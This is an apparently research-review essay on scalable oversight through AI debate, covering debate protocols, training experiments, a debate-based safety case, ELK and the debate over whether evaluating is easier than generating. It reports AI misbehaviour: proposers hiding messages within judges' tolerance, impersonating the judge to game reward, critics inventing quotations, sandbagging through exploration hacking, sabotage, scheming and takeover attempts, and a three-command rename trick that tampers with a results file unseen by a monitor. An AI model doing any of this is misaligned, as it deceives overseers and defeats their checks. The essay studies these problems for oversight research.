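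Next, the prover picks a step. If it bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is true, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when the step is false, so its average gain is zero. The prover can profit only if it knows which step is false, picks it and bets that 99.9% is too high, which exposes its own error.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator could give each step the same 99.9% probability when all 1,000 steps are true. The honest prover would then pick any step, bet that 99.9% is too low and gain only 0.001. The dishonest prover gets zero, so the payoffs barely distinguish the sound argument from the false one.

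Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, no matter how the errors coincide. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

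Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so their average error probability would have to be 17/66, or about one in four. Here ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50.

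The protocol sets its rewards according to the value of ρ that it allows. With ρ = 4 and one round of subclaims, an estimator that honestly accepts a true claim loses 1/16, or about 0.06, to the prover. Against the 1,000-step proof, the estimator would lose only 0.001 by pretending that one step is false, so it has an incentive to pretend. The protocol then rejects a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this outcome because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

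### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. First, a prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels. Second, for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second part does not require stability, so a dishonest prover can't avoid this limit by obfuscating.

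A prover trained to maximise its payoff, against an estimator that responds as well as it can, will therefore answer a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. But the conditions are strict. For 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and three levels, the prover must be able to answer all the subclaims, and its argument must be stable, on all but about one question in 25,600.

The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator by correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could detect an error, which requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find one.

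Three researchers who have since joined the paper found an error in the theorem's original definition of stability and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues replace the probabilities and bets with a random check. The proposer breaks the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit ρ, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. At the end of the debate, the judge checks the proposer's last answer.

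In the drug example, the critic picks one of the 66 supporting studies at random. If the proposer is wrong about the majority, it must also be wrong about at least 17 of these studies, so the critic picks one the proposer got wrong at least 26% of the time. The critic doesn't need to know anything about the studies, only how the conclusion depends on them. If the conclusion combines its subclaims by a different rule, the critic calculates which subclaims to pick more often.

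If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a proposer with a false claim has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of losing each debate. Over 191 debates, the chance that the proposer loses at least once is at least 95%. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Following the rules honestly is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover it faces, which makes training harder.

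Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn whether a bottom-level claim is true is to ask the judge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and depends on all of them, a protocol that is right 95% of the time requires at least 900 judgments. Better debate rules therefore can't help a critic that has to guess where the flaw is. The critic needs another way to find it, or the judge needs an easier way to check the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims, which usually depend on every step, and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

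The new protocol still assumes that a stable argument exists and that the proposer can find it and answer all its subclaims. Everyone also has to agree beforehand on how the subclaims combine, such as how many good studies it should take to justify a drug, and this can be the hardest thing to settle.

It also treats the judge's answers as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' views of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if a judge wrongly rejects only 2% of true answers, an honest proposer has a 98% chance of losing at least once when the debate is repeated 191 times, so a single loss no longer shows that its claim is false.

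### Correct verdicts and hidden messages

A proposer with the right answer can still choose how to argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, studies what other information this choice can convey to the judge.

In a 2024 debate protocol, the debaters go through a computation with random steps. At each step, the proposer reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The critic makes its own estimate and can challenge the report. If it does, the judge checks only that report. Because all these estimates come from samples, the judge has to tolerate small discrepancies.

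A proposer can hide a message within that tolerance. To convey the answer to a second yes-or-no question that the debate isn't about, it can raise every report by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lower every report by Δ if it is no. The paper proves that if Δ is small enough, the proposer wins almost as often as the computation would justify, to within about 1.4 percentage points. The information that the transcript reveals about the second question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the answer.

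The effect is slow under these rules. Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million steps. A proposer arguing in ordinary language has much more freedom. In the paper's example, a proposer debating whether a bridge is unsafe wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only accurate evidence, and choose the evidence that points to the maintenance crew.

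The judge could then reach the correct verdict and also blame the crew, perhaps wrongly. The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains about the second question, but it does not prove that the judge will blame the crew. A judge might not notice that information or might interpret it differently.

No single counterexample can expose this strategy, since each report is accurate enough to survive a challenge and the bias shows up only in the average. The paper therefore lets the critic challenge the average error over the last W reports. Random errors partly cancel in the average, so smaller shifts become detectable. With W = 10,000, if the claim is true, a proposer that shifts its reports by 1/15,000 or more wins at most one debate in 150, while one that reports honestly wins at least three in five. The judge has to check all 10,000 reports to settle such a challenge.

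### Training debaters

Experiments with language models have used much simpler debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The same model wrote a solution as proposer and a short objection to a solution as critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

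They compared this with training the proposer alone against the same judge. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer kept its accuracy.

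| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The lasting accuracy matters more than the small two-point gain, because people who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The critic also conceded often early in training but rarely later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

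When the judge could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and often persuaded the judge. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Here too, the critic could recognize a wrong solution but still had trouble showing the judge that it was wrong.

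These debates ended after one objection and at most one reply, and never narrowed down to a single step. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flawed solution can end in the right answer, so a judge who accepted that a step was wrong might still have to solve the problem.

Other training experiments have had conflicting results about what critics learn. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the proposer became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. In *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to defend assigned answers about long stories, and judges became more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves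 LLM Generalization* (2025) changed the debaters' prompts over 15 generations instead of training the models. Debaters that won more often also led judges to the right answer more often, which the paper calls relatively weak evidence that the best debaters would reveal the truth.

### When a debate helps the judge

Experiments with untrained debaters give some idea of which judges benefit from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A weaker model judged each answer after hearing either the proposer alone or both the proposer and a critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

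| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the distinction between refutations the judge confirms and those it takes on trust. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the first objection.

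People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of participants began with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

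An accuracy of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing between two options, so the debates left many people with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement helped people with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate, and the sketch argues for safety in four stages:

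1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first stage assumes that the system does not hold back during training. A system might instead engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. The developer would need evidence that the system is not giving up much reward by doing this. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for obtaining such evidence but do not yet know a reliable method.

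The second stage assumes that obfuscated arguments do not win. The sketch relies on prover–estimator debate to prevent this, which requires enough important questions to have stable arguments. The protocol would give no answer to questions without stable arguments, which is safe but not useful. The second stage also assumes that human judges, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough. The sketch excludes questions that depend on values and covers only research questions, where its authors expect people to have fewer systematic biases.

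The last stage assumes that a small number of errors cannot do great harm. In the sketch, the research system runs in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. If 1% of 1,000 such reports are wrong, the company receives ten wrong reports, and the safety case holds only if the company could act on any of them without great harm. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

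## Plans for research and for AI safety

Oversight matters most for proposals such as a method of training honest AI systems or a case for releasing a powerful one. A judge can't test such a proposal by running it on an input, and it usually contains many claims of different kinds. Even so, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, work by looking for counterexamples to safety plans.

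### The builder and the breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe their research as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it fails. If the builder can't show that the situation is implausible, they have to drop the strategy and propose another.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some actions would produce a reassuring video by replacing the diamond with a fake. To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the real diamond will be gone. The builder's task is to make the system report this. One round goes as follows:

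1. The builder adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of diamonds and robbers.
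3. The builder describes the reporter it wants, a "direct translator" that looks up where the predictor places the diamond and puts this into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a reporter that training might produce instead, a "human simulator" that works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.
5. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, or that training would favour the translator after all.

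People always reach the right conclusion in the training situations, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and get the same scores. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes. Once the system finds a way to swap the diamond without anyone being able to detect it on video, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

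In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. This reporter would notice every trick a human operator could devise, but miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. The breaker objects that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. This objection matters only because ARC wants a strategy that needs little more computing power than ordinary training. A builder who had promised honesty with no limit on computing power could dismiss it.

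### Why an imagined case counts

The breaker can refute the builder's claim even though nobody has built the vault, because the builder claims that the strategy produces an honest reporter in every plausible situation. Likewise, a critic can refute a claim about a program by working out its output on paper.

ARC counts a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

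No validator can decide whether a situation is plausible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano treats a story about failure as plausible until he finds that it contradicts itself or known facts. In one of his stories, an AI system predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. In a revised version, the system uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but still foreign to people, and the same failure occurs. The original counterexample was inadmissible, but it led him to one that he thinks could happen.

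A judge need not trust the breaker to confirm that the translator and the simulator give the same answers in training. Knowing whether training would produce the simulator is harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The breaker therefore refutes the claim that a strategy works in every plausible case, but not the claim that it will probably work on next year's model.

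Christiano aims for the stronger claim because he fears that a method that works on current systems could fail with little warning soon after AI systems surpass people. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. Even with such a strategy, he would expect years of practical work before anyone could rely on it.

A theorem can rule out many strategies at once. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if it trains the agent on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem does not rule out strategies that examine a model's internal workings, or strategies that usually succeed.

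### Leike's case that evaluating is easier

ARC's researchers played both roles themselves, but Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, hoped that AI systems would take over most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that people could then focus on evaluating the results, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

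His closest comparison is with academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12. Yet when two committees assessed the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, and both committees can miss the same flaw.

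Leike also argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, even a human researcher who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince others. But reviewers of human research rely partly on the researcher's honesty. A person's proposal may contain mistakes, but the person usually hasn't chosen them to escape reviewers' notice.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that if AI assistants reliably pointed out flaws, people could use any alignment research in which the assistants found no flaw that people could confirm. This is easier than finding every flaw unaided, but it would also let through research whose only flaws are ones people can't confirm even with help.

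Leike names two situations in which evaluating may be much harder. The first is when a proposal is designed to deceive. For example, someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the training code. The second is when code is too dangerous to run before review. Rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

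He doubts that people alone could reject every bad alignment proposal, but he is more optimistic that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than people with the same assistance can write them.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that evaluating is not easier than generating in general. People who think it is often have NP problems in mind, whose answers are easy to check by definition. He gives the counterexample that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

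Wentworth says everyday examples are selected in the same way, because people tend to outsource work whose results they can check. Reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence.

The hardest properties to check are those that must hold in every case. A buyer who wants secure software needs to know that no input gives an attacker access, and a dishonest programmer can choose where to hide one that does. The buyer may also not know what to ask for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces his differences with Christiano to how easy they think verification is, since easy verification would let people delegate almost any work.

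Christiano replies that a judge doesn't have to evaluate every possible program. A judge who asked for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. If a program seems obvious to the judge but contains a hidden trick, Christiano expects that somebody could point out the trick and the judge would then see it.

He answers the point about software security in the same way. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a vulnerability, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. If the judge can't follow the report, the critic can demonstrate the vulnerability by breaking into a test copy of the program. He asks for examples of vulnerabilities that people find hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Some contests reward programs that look harmless but misbehave, and in the results he had seen, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once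 they knew where it was.

Wentworth doubts that the lack of such examples shows much, because people would rarely notice a flaw that is hard to confirm. Christiano responds that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common each kind is. They can do this with software, where a successful attack eventually settles who was right.

In much of their disagreement, Christiano and Wentworth are discussing different tasks. Christiano's replies are strong when a critic has found a flaw and the judge has to confirm it, and the experiments on programs support him. Wentworth's objection is strong when the judge has to conclude that no serious flaw remains. One reader of their exchange asked how finding and fixing one problem after another could ever justify that conclusion.

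How reliably reviewers must catch flaws depends partly on how much harm one missed flaw can do. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching misconduct is enough for delegation. Suppose an AI system sabotages its work repeatedly and reviewers have a 20% chance of catching each attempt. They have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, and can then stop using the system. But if one successful attempt causes irreversible harm, an 80% chance of missing it is unacceptable.

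### Research with no clear test

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. It presents work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods as the most promising, and suggests that this work could help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It considers a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

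The main difficulty is that the work includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment on one model shows about another. Training agents on human approval will not fix this, because it removes only the errors that people recognise.

AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A critic could easily demonstrate this flaw once it thought to look at the filename.

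Other errors arise only when results from several papers are combined. Suppose the odds that a new agent is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability that the agent is scheming is then still about 10%.

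A critic might find no mistake in any of the ten papers. It can point out that they share a theory, but the judge still has to decide how likely that theory is to be wrong. According to the paper, existing debate protocols probably can't handle this, because they assume that the judge can answer each small question and that the answers combine in a simple way.

### Blaming another assumption

Even a clear failure may not refute a plan's main claim. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge as a whole. He held that people can keep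 any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

It is sometimes right to blame an assumption. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unknown planet, but it did not exist. Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

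When a safety plan's prediction fails, its proposer can blame many assumptions other than the plan's main claim. Suppose a plan relies on the claim that a certain training method stops models from deceiving users, but a model trained this way lies in an evaluation. The proposer can say that the model recognised the test as artificial, that the grader misread its answer, or that a bug spoiled the training. Any of these may be true. If the prediction rests on ten auxiliary assumptions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

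The counterexamples to programs also depended on auxiliary assumptions, such as a correct reference answer, but researchers could test these separately. Similarly, before a safety plan is tested, a judge can ask the proposer to list its assumptions, say how to check each one, and specify a result that would lead it to give up the main claim. If the proposer then blames the grader, the judge can have other people grade the same answers. The proposer can still dismiss the result by blaming an assumption that nobody can check separately, such as that the model did not recognise the test.

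### Redefining, restricting and repairing

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, using a formula of Euler's as his main example. According to the formula, the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

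A defender of the formula can respond in several ways:

- Redefine the terms. The defender says that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron, the kind of solid that the formula describes.
- Restrict the claim. The defender now claims the formula only for convex solids, which have no hollows or dents.
- Repair the argument. One proof removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This fails for the hollow cube, because the inner surface stays closed. The defender therefore limits the formula to solids whose surface can be flattened in this way.

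Lakatos preferred the repair because it involves using the counterexample to find out what the proof depends on. People learn nothing from redefining the terms, and a restriction may exclude far more cases than necessary.

All three responses are possible in AI safety. Suppose a company claims that its model never deceives users, and a critic shows that the model gave a customer a false delivery date to close a sale. The company can call this "salesmanship" instead of deception. It can restrict the claim to medical advice, which may make the claim true but no longer covers shopping. Or it can discover that the training rewarded sales without checking what the model said, and change the reward.

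When every strategy Christiano can think of fails, he may narrow his claim by openly adding an assumption about the world that rules out some of the failure stories. Others can then dispute the assumption. A judge can insist on the same openness by keeping each version of a claim and asking whether the latest one still covers the intended use.

### What repeated repair selects for

Repeated repairs can also mislead a judge, even when they are honest. Suppose only one plan in 100 is sound, and a critic detects 90% of the unsound ones and never objects to a sound one. If the proposer keeps submitting new plans until one passes, it needs about nine attempts on average, and the plan that passes has a 91% chance of being unsound. Even if the critic detected 99% of unsound plans, that chance would be 50%.

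Repairs usually keep most of the earlier plan, so the figures will differ, but the same selection effect applies. Each round removes a flaw that the critic can find and leaves the others in place. A repair can also add new flaws. If each repair has a 5% chance of introducing a flaw that the critic can't detect, there is a 64% chance that 20 repairs introduce at least one.

A participant in the discussion of Leike's essay illustrated the problem with deliberately extreme numbers. In the example, 2^200 texts look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picked one of these texts at random would almost never pick a correct one, and selecting harder for texts that look promising would not help.

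Another participant objected that the same calculation would also discredit human research, since people write only a tiny fraction of the possible convincing texts. How a proposal is produced therefore matters, as well as how many convincing proposals exist. A researcher trying to find the truth does not choose among them at random, but a proposer trained to satisfy a critic may come closer to doing so, especially if training never rewards it for being right about flaws the critic misses.

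The judge should therefore know how many versions the critic rejected before one passed. Keeping a second critic out of the process until the end also helps, because the proposer can't have adapted to that critic's objections, although both critics may miss the same flaws. Once the proposer revises the plan to answer the second critic's objections, the judge needs a new critic for the next version.

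### Tests that nobody can afford to run

For some claims, the only decisive counterexample would be a disaster. One example is the claim that an AI system will not try to take control of its developer's computers, even when it could succeed. A critic could refute this by giving the system a real opportunity and showing that the system takes it, but by then the system might be beyond anyone's control.

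Repeated trials don't solve the problem. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million uses without such an attempt to show that the rate is below one in a million. In most fields, people learn from failures and correct their mistakes, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* stresses that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

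Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated environment, and weaker models they have trained to misbehave. A failure in a simulation can decisively refute a claim that covers simulations. But if the claim is about real opportunities to misbehave, the proposer can answer that the system knew it was in a simulation. A success is open to the same doubt, because a system that recognises the simulation may behave well only there.

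ARC's imagined cases are another substitute. They require no experiments and can describe systems far more capable than any that exist, but the judge has to decide whether a case is plausible without seeing it happen.

### Turning parts of a plan into universal claims

A proposer can often restate part of a plan so that one practical test could refute that part. This works for limits on what a system can access, the kinds of action a monitor must catch, and steps in a mathematical proof. It also works for statements about the evidence, such as "all 40 experiments used the final version of the model". It doesn't work for judgements about how much evidence is enough, which line of research is most promising, or whether good behaviour in tests will continue after release.

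Suppose a plan to have AI agents study the safety of a new model promises that "agents cannot tamper with their results". The proposer could answer almost any failure by disputing what counts as tampering. The proposer could instead claim that whenever a sequence of up to 50 commands run from an agent's account in the test environment changes the results file, the monitor raises an alarm within a minute.

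The critic replies with three commands that give the results file a second name, write a better score to it under that name, and delete the second name. The judge runs them in a disposable copy of the environment, sees the score change, and waits. If no alarm sounds within a minute, the claim is false. The judge doesn't need to know how the monitor works or why the critic thought of using a second name.

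The proposer may have changed only the monitor's rule about second names, so a critic that did not take part in the repair should search the repaired version for counterexamples. The judge should also check that the claim still covers every change to the file, not only changes made under its original name.
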